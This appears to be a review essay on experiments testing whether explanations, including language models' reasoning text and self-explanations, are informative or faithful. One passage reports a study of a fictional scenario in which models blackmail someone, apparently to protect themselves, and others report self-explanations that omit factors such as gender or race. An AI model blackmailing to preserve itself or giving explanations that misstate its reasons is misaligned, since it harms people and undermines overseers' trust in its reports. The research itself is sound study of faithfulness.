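*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) taught people two chess tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk attempted up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles, each of which took two correct moves to solve. The program marked every move right or wrong and, during practice, recommended the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation, a second saw a placebic explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous",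 and a third saw an informative one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations.

They scored each attempt with this formula:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

A person who solved a puzzle in two moves and 50 seconds would score 1/√100 = 0.1, and faster solutions with fewer mistakes would score higher.

| Explanations in practice | Average practice score | Average test score | People with usable test attempts |
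|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 20 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 25 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | 25 |

In the test, people who had seen informative explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen placebic ones, but not significantly higher than those who had seen none. For someone who made no mistakes, the gap between the informative and placebic groups is equivalent to finishing in about 30 seconds instead of 48.

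These results are less certain than they appear. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. The share discarded was similar in each group, so the exclusions probably did not create the difference. But most people contributed several attempts, and the researchers describe no adjustment for this. If they treated the attempts as independent, they overstated how certain the difference is.

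After the test, 96 people rated their satisfaction with the practice section, their satisfaction with the AI agent and the power of its explanations. None of the three ratings differed significantly between groups. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebic explanations to be more satisfying than none, as Eiband and colleagues' results suggested, but people without explanations were, if anything, slightly more satisfied. The screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have been annoying.

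Shymanski and colleagues take the similar ratings as evidence that an explanation's quality makes no difference to satisfaction as long as the explanation is coherent and relevant. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. At least 26 of the people who gave ratings had no usable test attempts, so the ratings and the scores come from partly different people.

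### Choosing when to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment by the same team on a different task. Its 189 participants chose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later means fewer but larger payments. After each of ten practice scenarios, participants saw the best age according to a public calculator and how many years off they had been. One group of 63 saw nothing else. A second saw placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third saw informative ones, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

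In ten further scenarios without explanations, the informative group was off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group that had received no explanations. The informative group was significantly more accurate than the placebic group and earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. Placebic explanations were no better than none, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of half a year between the two.

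Satisfaction with the agent was almost identical for placebic and informative explanations. Shymanski and colleagues could rule out a difference as large as half a point on the seven-point scale, which is better evidence of similar satisfaction than the chess study's lack of a significant difference. Again, people given placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than people given none.

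Some ratings followed performance. People with smaller test errors were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and rated the explanations as more powerful (−0.32), but satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to error (−0.07). The wording of the statements people rated probably explains much of this difference. One statement about practice was "The practice section prepared me well for the test section", which people could judge by how the test had gone. The statements about the agent included "I enjoyed the AI agent", which has little to do with learning.

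Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived explanatory power reflect how well people did, whatever explanations they saw. But informative explanations improved performance, so they should have raised these ratings indirectly. Test errors were about 0.6 standard deviations smaller with informative explanations than with placebic ones. Given the correlation of 0.39, this improvement should raise satisfaction with practice by only about 0.23 standard deviations (0.6 × 0.39). Informative explanations did score higher, by 0.23 on satisfaction with practice, which is too small a difference for groups of 63 to detect reliably, and by 0.30 on perceived explanatory power. So these two ratings may well contain some information about the explanations, but a designer would need several hundred participants to extract it, far more than were needed to identify the better explanations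 from test scores.

Neither experiment tested faithfulness. The chess explanations covered why a move was good, not how the program had found it. The informative pension explanations reflected the calculator's logic, but the placebic ones did not misdescribe it.

### Directions to a hidden treasure

Ratings were much more informative in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026). The explanations in this study were route directions written by people. These can be right or wrong about a map, but they don't describe a model's reasons, so faithfulness to a model doesn't apply to them.

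Fifty people saw 24 maps of a dungeon and wrote a message for each to guide a partner to the treasure. The partner would see only the area around their own position. To grade the 1,200 messages, Zhou and colleagues used a simulated partner. A language model translated each message into instructions for a planning program, covering which moves to prefer and which parts of the map to head for. The program then tried to reach the treasure, also seeing only its surroundings. If the instructions were unusable or kept leading to dead ends, it requested a new translation. After several attempts, the message received a score:

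quality = −α × retranslations − β × shortest path + γ × success rate

Retranslations are the average number of requests per attempt. The shortest path is the number of steps in the best successful attempt, or the maximum allowed if every attempt failed. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. With illustrative weights of 1, 0.1 and 10, a message with one retranslation, a shortest path of 20 steps and a 90% success rate scores −1 − 2 + 9 = 6. A message with four retranslations, a shortest path of 40 steps and a 40% success rate scores −4 − 4 + 4 = −4.

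Zhou and colleagues used these scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. One bad message was "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map." A good one for the same map gave directions by landmark, such as going left as far as a wooden box and then up to a wall.

Fifty people searched for the treasure without help, and another 150 received one message per map. Messages shortened paths by an average of 7.7 steps across all three grades, and each increase in grade shortened them by a further 3.7 steps. This implies that even the bad messages shortened paths by about 4 steps, although Zhou and colleagues do not report a separate test of those.

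Another 50 people rated the messages' helpfulness from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by about 18 points with each increase of one grade, a very large effect. The grades came entirely from the simulated partner, so neither result was built into them. Raters also seem to have valued what helped navigators. On average, they gave 25 points to messages that only indicated a destination and 62 to messages that only explained how to move. Navigators took an average of 25 steps when a message explained how to move and 34 when it did not.

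For some messages, people's ratings did not match the simulated partner's performance. Fifteen messages had ratings of at least 70 but led the simulated partner to the treasure less than 70% of the time. For another 19, the reverse was true. The first 15 were about twice as long as the other 19 (35 words against 17) and contained exact step counts more often (60% against 16%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people read such details as a sign of care, while the simulated partner went wrong after a single misplaced step. They do not report how real navigators did with these messages, so the raters may have been right.

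### Guessing a game-playing agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing lives quickly. One hundred people each answered four questions with each of four types of explanation. For each question, they chose which of the four goals the agent had, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

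The first type was a video of the agent's play after a similar moment in training. The second was a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The third was a description in words of the agent's next action, and the last was a saliency map of what had most influenced that action. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident", and "unconfident" includes "very unconfident".

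| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 35% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 29% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 23% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 38% of those were correct. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, which showed what the agent went on to do. With the description of the next action, people did barely better than guessing, yet they felt they understood it almost as well as the video. A single move is easy to understand but compatible with almost any goal. The expected rewards produced the second-best accuracy but the lowest ratings. Most of their advantage in accuracy came from the agent that tried to lose lives, which was the only one with negative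 rewards.

When people saw saliency maps, their most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, they most often chose eating dots as the goal of the agent that was trying to lose lives. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people thought mattered for each goal differed from those the agents' neural networks used, which is what belief projection would predict. They did not measure faithfulness, and each explanation could have been faithful to one aspect of the agent while revealing little about its goal.

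### When checking is possible

The navigation results fit the idea that people give informative ratings when they can check an explanation against its consequences. Raters saw the whole map, so they could trace where each message led without walking the route. The goal-guessing results for the video also fit, although Towers and colleagues do not describe giving people feedback on their guesses.

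The chess and pension experiments are harder to reconcile with it. Participants learned after every answer whether they were right, but were no more satisfied with an agent that gave informative explanations. This is probably because the feedback tested their answers, not the explanations. "This move is the most advantageous" is true whenever the program recommends the best move, so the outcome on the board can't disprove it. Directions that lead into a wall, by contrast, are plainly wrong. People can catch a false explanation by checking it, but to notice that a true one is uninformative, they would have to ask what they had learned from it or see a better explanation.

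Comparing explanations might therefore matter more than checking. The navigation raters judged three messages for each map, while the chess and pension participants saw only one kind of explanation. But comparison does not seem to be enough, since people in the Ms. Pacman experiment saw all four types of explanation and still rated the nearly useless description of the next action about as highly as the video. Comparison may not be necessary either, because each person in the alien study saw one type of advice and average ratings still followed faithfulness.

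Feedback can also be too ambiguous to help. In Baer and colleagues' time series experiment, individual ratings were mostly a poor guide to accuracy despite feedback during training. Someone who predicted wrongly could not tell whether the heatmap was wrong or they had misread the curve. Players in Kuhl and colleagues' Alien Zoo rated both kinds of suggestion about equally. They could see that the suggestions they received worked, but not whether the other kind would have worked better.

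These results support a narrower version of the idea, that ratings are informative when an explanation makes a claim that could be false and the reader can check it. Unfaithful explanations usually make such claims, but readers usually can't check them. For example, highlighting "great" in the toy review makes a false claim about the classifier, but a reader could discover this only by deleting the word. The people who edited hotel reviews could make this check, but the researchers did not ask them to rate the explanations.

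Trying to use an explanation may also make people less confident that they understand the system. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied whether people without technical training overestimate how well they understand an AI system from explanations of single predictions. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that participants consistently rated their own understanding lower after having to apply it. But if everyone lowers their ratings by the same amount, the ratings don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones any better. None of these experiments gave feedback to only some of the people who saw the same explanations, which would be the most direct test of whether feedback makes ratings more informative.

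## Whether readers can see how a language model used its reasoning

Readers can check the arithmetic in a language model's reasoning text and whether each sentence follows from the last. But a sentence may be correct without having affected what the model wrote next, and a reader can't rerun the model without that sentence to find out. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, reran models in this way and tested whether people could tell which sentences had an effect.

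### Removing one sentence at a time

To find out what influenced a particular sentence, the target, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence and kept everything else. They then had the model write the target again from what was left. The deleted sentence counted as an influence if the new sentence differed in meaning from the original:

c influences t if M(question, sentences 1 to t − 1) ≉ M(question, the same sentences without c)

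Here t is the target, c is the deleted sentence, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The test excludes the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if it were deleted. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word, so random variation could not cause a difference.

Another language model scored the similarity of the old and new sentences on a scale up to 10. Levy and colleagues counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded pairs that scored in between. They checked 200 of the judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

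In their main example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to pick the one sentence among these four that had influenced it:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | A remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
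| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | A proposal to start with the components of the problem |

The answer is C. Without C, the model wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find". Without B, the model could still read the distance in the problem, although B looks like the obvious choice because it also contains the distance.

### How people did

Levy and colleagues gave 50 questions like this to 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree and English as their first language. The questions came from 30 reasoning texts, in which two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each solved 15 school mathematics problems. As a hint, participants also saw the start of the sentence that the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. High scorers earned a bonus.

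The average score was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Education, a scientific background, frequency of AI use and familiarity with reasoning text made no significant difference. People spent a median of 44 seconds on a question, and those who took longer did no better. How well people expected to do was also unrelated to their scores (correlation −0.09).

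The results for education and experience are less informative than they look, because there was not much real variation in skill for them to explain. Scores on the 50 questions had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points, and luck alone can produce one of about 6.

Answers that most readers agreed on were not more likely to be right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and the paper's introduction and results report that this answer was right 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions, since 10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%. Across all 50 questions, the most popular answer was also right 40% of the time. Random choices would do that well only about once in 70 attempts, so readers' shared interpretation of the text was somewhat informative.

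Participants scored 37.8% on the texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen-3. A score below chance suggests that people were drawn to the wrong sentences rather than guessing. But the two models' texts supplied different questions, roughly 25 each, and the statistical comparison did not account for some questions being harder than others. The gap may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

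### What a wrong answer means

Levy and colleagues argue that the test measures a necessary condition for understanding. If readers are wrong about which steps a later step depended on, their conclusions from those links may also be wrong, and the text cannot serve as a faithful explanation for them. The researchers also consider the test lenient, because finding one link among four options is easier than finding every link in the text.

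The argument depends on what counts as a link. Some of the changes that Levy and colleagues counted made little difference to the solution, and regenerating a single sentence can't show whether the route to the answer changed. In a problem about dance classes, the target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Without an earlier sentence proposing to calculate 25% of 16, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25. That is the same calculation in another form, yet the two sentences must have scored 2 or less for similarity, because the pair was included. In a problem about an interrupted download, Levy and colleagues deleted a sentence proposing to break the problem into parts. The model then proposed to break it down step by step, which more or less restored the deleted sentence. The sprint example may be similar, since the model could have stated the length of a sprint one sentence later.

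The test can also miss real influences. One question was about a problem in which Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and the target multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four. Most people chose the sentence that introduced the "four times". This counted as wrong because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. These readers overlooked the repetition, but they were right that the model needed the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem inside models, which can often reach the same result by several routes. Deleting a step may then have no effect because another route still produces the result.

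Barez and colleagues also warn that, as in other deletion tests, the model may be reacting to unnatural text rather than to the loss of the sentence.

Another difficulty is that at temperature 0 the model always writes the most likely next word, so deleting a sentence can reveal a small change in probability and miss a large one. In a problem about buying glasses, the model worked out a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," was deleted, the model went straight on to state the total cost, so the opening counted as an influence. Perhaps an empty phrase does affect whether this model checks its work, but the deletion may have changed the probabilities only slightly. If "Wait" had a 51% chance of coming next and "Therefore" had 49%, a deletion that swapped these figures would count as an influence, although it shifted each probability by only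 2 points. A deletion that cut the chance of "Wait" from 95% to 55% would not count, because "Wait" would still be the most likely word.

The experiment also did not compare the models' reasoning with reasoning written by people. Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language under "vastly different rules than humans", but readers might do just as badly at guessing which sentence in a person's notes led to the next one. This would be hard to test, because people would still remember a sentence after it was deleted from their notes.

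The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that people can't predict what a model would write if one sentence were missing, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem. Someone could know that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 and still get the sprint question wrong.

### Better measures of influence

Other researchers have measured influence in ways that avoid some of these problems. Their results help show how far a text's apparent logic matches how the model used the text, although they did not test readers.

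Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single run is too little evidence for causal claims. They had models continue from the same point 100 times and compared the outcomes with and without a given sentence. If the content of a removed sentence came back later, they removed it again. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, though a reader would naturally take that sentence as the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This result supports Levy and colleagues' conclusion better than most of their own examples do, because it concerns the model's decision and not just its next sentence.

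Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences changed the models' decisions much less than inserting sentences the models had produced at that point. An experiment that relies on artificial edits can therefore make reasoning text look less important than it is.

Planning sentences also mattered in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studied 20 reasoning texts on difficult mathematics problems. Sentences about what to do next affected the final answer more than calculations did, because the calculations often followed from a plan already made. So the answer to the sprint question may reflect something real, even though it looks odd.

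Bogdan and colleagues' measures of influence between sentences did not agree closely. One replaced a sentence and let the model continue, and the other stopped the model from attending to the sentence while it processed later ones. Their correlation averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard this as substantial, given that the methods capture partly different kinds of influence and one is noisy. A reader who matched one measure perfectly could still do poorly on the other.

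Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, compared the second of these measures with the connections people see in a text. Four annotators, working in pairs, marked how the steps in 31 reasoning texts were connected, for example as premise and result, and agreed very closely (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Lee and colleagues then had a language model mark many more texts in the same way. For one model's solutions to competition mathematics, the measured influences predicted these connections barely better than a rule that linked each step to the nearest earlier ones. As with the popular answers in Levy and colleagues' test, people can agree about how a text fits together without describing how the model used it.

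A more favourable result comes from Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, who measured influence by degree. A language model first identified the earlier steps that each step needs for its logic. Liu and colleagues then measured how much those supporting steps helped the model predict the new step, and how much all the other earlier steps added:

share outside the logic = added by other steps / (gained from supporting steps + added by other steps)

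If the supporting steps improve the prediction by 8 units and the other steps add 2, the other steps' share is 20%. For a Qwen model on a set of mathematics problems, this share averaged about 18% over the whole text and 3% for the final answer. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, it was 26% over the whole text. By this measure, when the model relied on its earlier steps, it relied mostly on the ones a logical reader would expect.

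The method favours that conclusion because it counts any information found in both supporting and other steps as coming from the supporting ones. The removal test does the opposite with repeated information, since deleting one copy changes nothing. This may explain part of the contrast between 18% and people's near-chance scores. Liu and colleagues also measured how much information lay outside the logic, but not whether a reader could find it.

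Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) later offered an explanation, in *State over Tokens*, for why reasoning text can be necessary to a model but misleading to a reader. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add only one word to a whiteboard before each wipe. The words have to help that person continue, but they need not record every calculation or mean the same thing to an onlooker as to the writer. For example, a program could store the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and subtract ten whenever it needed the true values. This shows that text can work without being readable, but not how often models write in such a code. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that ordinary meaning still matters a lot.

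Reasoning text might also help people predict a model's behaviour or catch its mistakes, even if they can't tell which sentences influenced which. People's preferences seem to be a poor guide to how well it does this, too. In a 50-person study by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, the formats people preferred were not the ones that best helped them find errors.

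### Asking people to rate faithfulness directly

Levy and colleagues tested what readers could work out, but did not ask how faithful the texts seemed. Aziz (2026) collected faithfulness ratings for *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland. Eight people rated explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, each on a five-point scale. They saw every case in four versions: a BERT classifier's verdict alone, an explanation written independently by a GPT language model, one GPT wrote after seeing BERT's verdict, and one GPT wrote using SHAP scores for the importance of each word.

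People's ratings of faithfulness were almost uncorrelated with the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness (all correlations were below 0.03). People trusted the classifier's wrong verdicts almost as much as its correct ones, with average trust in the wrong ones 96–98% as high. All three kinds of GPT explanation scored significantly higher than the BERT baseline on all three scales.

The thesis took its ground truth from HateXplain, a dataset in which human annotators marked the words that justified calling a post hateful. An explanation counted as faithful if it matched those words, whatever BERT had relied on. The near-zero correlations therefore do not show that people fail to recognise faithfulness to BERT. They do suggest that people's ratings did not even track how well explanations matched other people's reasons, though eight raters are too few to establish this.

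Aziz attributes the high ratings of GPT's explanations to their fluency. But the baseline was a verdict with no explanation, so people may have preferred any explanation to none. A clumsily worded explanation with the same content would have been a better comparison.

Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points. This increase is small but in the right direction, since only that version gave GPT any information about which words had affected BERT's verdict. Ratings may also have risen because references to important words sounded more technical. Unlike the participants in the alien study, the raters had no way to check the explanations.

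## Predicting a language model's behaviour from its own explanations

One way to check a model's explanation of its own answer is to ask it a related question. Suppose a model turns down a job applicant and explains that gender played no part. If the explanation is true, the model should also turn down an otherwise identical applicant of a different gender. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They treat an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

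Mayne and colleagues wanted to replace an older test, in which researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer and its explanation leaves out the hint, the explanation is unfaithful. In an online summary, they write that newer models rarely follow such hints, so the test now detects little. Anthropic dropped the test when evaluating its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

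### Measuring how much an explanation helps

The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, then predicts how the model will answer the related question. It makes this prediction once without the model's explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) compares the two:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The observer makes 30 mistakes per 100 predictions without explanations and 21 with them, so the explanations remove 30% of the mistakes. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means that explanations made predictions worse.

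The questions come from seven datasets. Six contain records about people, for tasks such as predicting whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Mayne and colleagues turned each record into a short description and paired it with another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. An earlier method, which changes one feature at a time, gave them a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The seventh dataset contains computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

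The observers were five language models: gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. They were instructed to predict the other model's answer even if they disagreed with it. No people took part, although the online summary describes the measure as whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also uses NSG with a model as the observer.

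### What the explanations added

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including the leading commercial models of the time. Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of every model, raising accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows seven of the models. Its last column gives the share of predictions that all five observers got wrong after reading the explanation.

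| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
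| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least informative explanations, but beyond a modest size, informativeness showed no clear trend with model size. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest NSG, ahead of all eight commercial models. In the Qwen family, the explanations written for users helped observers predict behaviour better than the models' reasoning text did, which was about five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that observers may have struggled to find the relevant parts of the longer text.

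To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having joined less than three years earlier, and Sonnet's focused on her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the related question, she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly from each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

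Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions, but acknowledge that a model might simply have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. The advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models. Across the families, other models' explanations provided 88–95% as much benefit as a model's own. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

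Some of the gain may not depend on the stated reasons. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, observers without explanations often expected it to change its answer. As an observer, Qwen3-32B made this mistake 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them, a drop of 18.4 points before rounding. Mayne and colleagues describe this as explanations correcting a bias in the observers, but an explanation that argued firmly for the original answer could do the same, whatever had led the model to that answer. If the models kept their answers in about 65% of the pairs, this effect would account for all of Qwen3-32B's 11.9-point gain (0.65 × 18.4 ≈ 12), and the explanations would not have helped it predict changes.

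GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the better observers, had less room to improve. They predicted 78–79% of answers correctly without explanations and gained about 5 percentage points with them, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three observers.

### Explanations that misled every observer

Even with explanations, observers got about one prediction in five wrong. All five observers were wrong in about 7% of cases for the commercial models and 15% for the smallest model. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading. That term is a little too strong, because their definition does not require the observers to have been right without the explanations. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

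In the clearest example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have matching occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude's explanation was that it should not take active measures that cause direct harm, and GPT-5.2's was that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the men and women changed places, both models chose to swerve, contrary to the principles they had given, so the men died in both versions. Neither explanation gave gender as a reason.

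Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part. But a reader of the first answer would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the principle is reasonable and supports the choice to continue. Only the second question shows that the principle did not determine the choice.

In another example, from a task about incomes in 1994, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive and mentioned neither race nor marital status, yet it reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Such cases do not seem to reflect a general pattern of concealment, though. Across the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude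 that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the factors most relevant to the task.

Averages can also hide subjects on which explanations don't help observers or even mislead them. Across all models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an overall NSG of 33.7%, but its NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning that observers made almost a third more mistakes when they saw its explanations. Someone who had come to trust this model's explanations of medical predictions would have been misled by its explanations of moral choices.

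So a model's explanations can be informative on average even though some of them mislead, and readers have little to help them tell which ones do. The model's stated confidence in its answer helps somewhat. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved observers' accuracy by 17 points when it reported high confidence, 9 points when medium and 3 points when low. This pattern held for the commercial models but not consistently for the smaller open ones. These are also average gains, so a confident answer can still come with a misleading explanation.

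### People as observers

People may get less from these explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions requiring some general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. This is forward simulation, as in the time series experiment, but with explanations in words.

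Explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, too few to distinguish from chance. Participants also always made their predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice or a second look at the question could explain some of the improvement. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, but their results are much better evidence that explanations make people more confident in their predictions.

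Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Sometimes a plausible detail led people away from a correct guess. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

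Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, whose accuracy rose by about 30 and 15 points on average. These gains are not directly comparable with people's 2 points, because the language models judged more explanations and could decline to predict. But on the questions that people had answered, their predictions matched a language model's only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Language models' gains may therefore not be a good guide to people's gains.

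Language models used as observers can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. Poché and colleagues found that they predicted a classifier's outputs from background knowledge. Mayne and colleagues partly control for this by comparing predictions made with and without explanations, since the observers have the same knowledge both times. This comparison can't show that a person would draw the same conclusions from an explanation. Poché and colleagues report that Hong and Roth have since found self-explanations to be much better guides to a model's behaviour than feature attributions put into words.

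### Plausible explanations and precise ones

Mayne and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the explanations, but an earlier experiment did collect ratings. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now far out of date. In its main example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. The explanation is coherent and factually sound. It implies that pork belly should also be hard to find, but GPT-4 answered that it was not.

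Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The measure is:

precision = follow-up questions that the model answered as implied / follow-up questions with an implied answer

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. On general-knowledge questions, precision averaged about 80%. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect very bad explanations. Unlike NSG, precision includes no comparison with predictions made without the explanation, so part of the 80% may reflect questions whose answers were easy to guess.

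People also rated how plausible the explanations were, judging their factual correctness and logical coherence. For each question, Chen and colleagues correlated the plausibility and precision of four explanations, two from each model. The average correlation was 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks instead of scores. Plausibility ratings from different people correlated at about 0.38, so the raters agreed to some extent, but what they agreed on was unrelated to precision.

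Noise must have weakened the correlation somewhat, especially as each precision score was based on only about six follow-up questions. But even if the true correlation were five times the measured one, it would be only about 0.1. This result is some of the most direct evidence that plausibility is a poor guide to what a language model will do. It covers only ordinary explanations from two models, and ratings might be better at identifying the forced justifications, many of which would have contained obvious errors.

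In the Casablanca example, a rater could check whether Moroccans eat much pork, but not whether GPT-4 would apply the same reasoning to pork belly. Chen and colleagues warn that training models to give explanations people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more precise.

A more recent experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's reasoning text leads other models to the same answer. They removed statements of the final answer from the text and gave the rest to other models to use in place of their own reasoning. On medical calculations, this raised the models' agreement with one another from 25% to as much as 66%.

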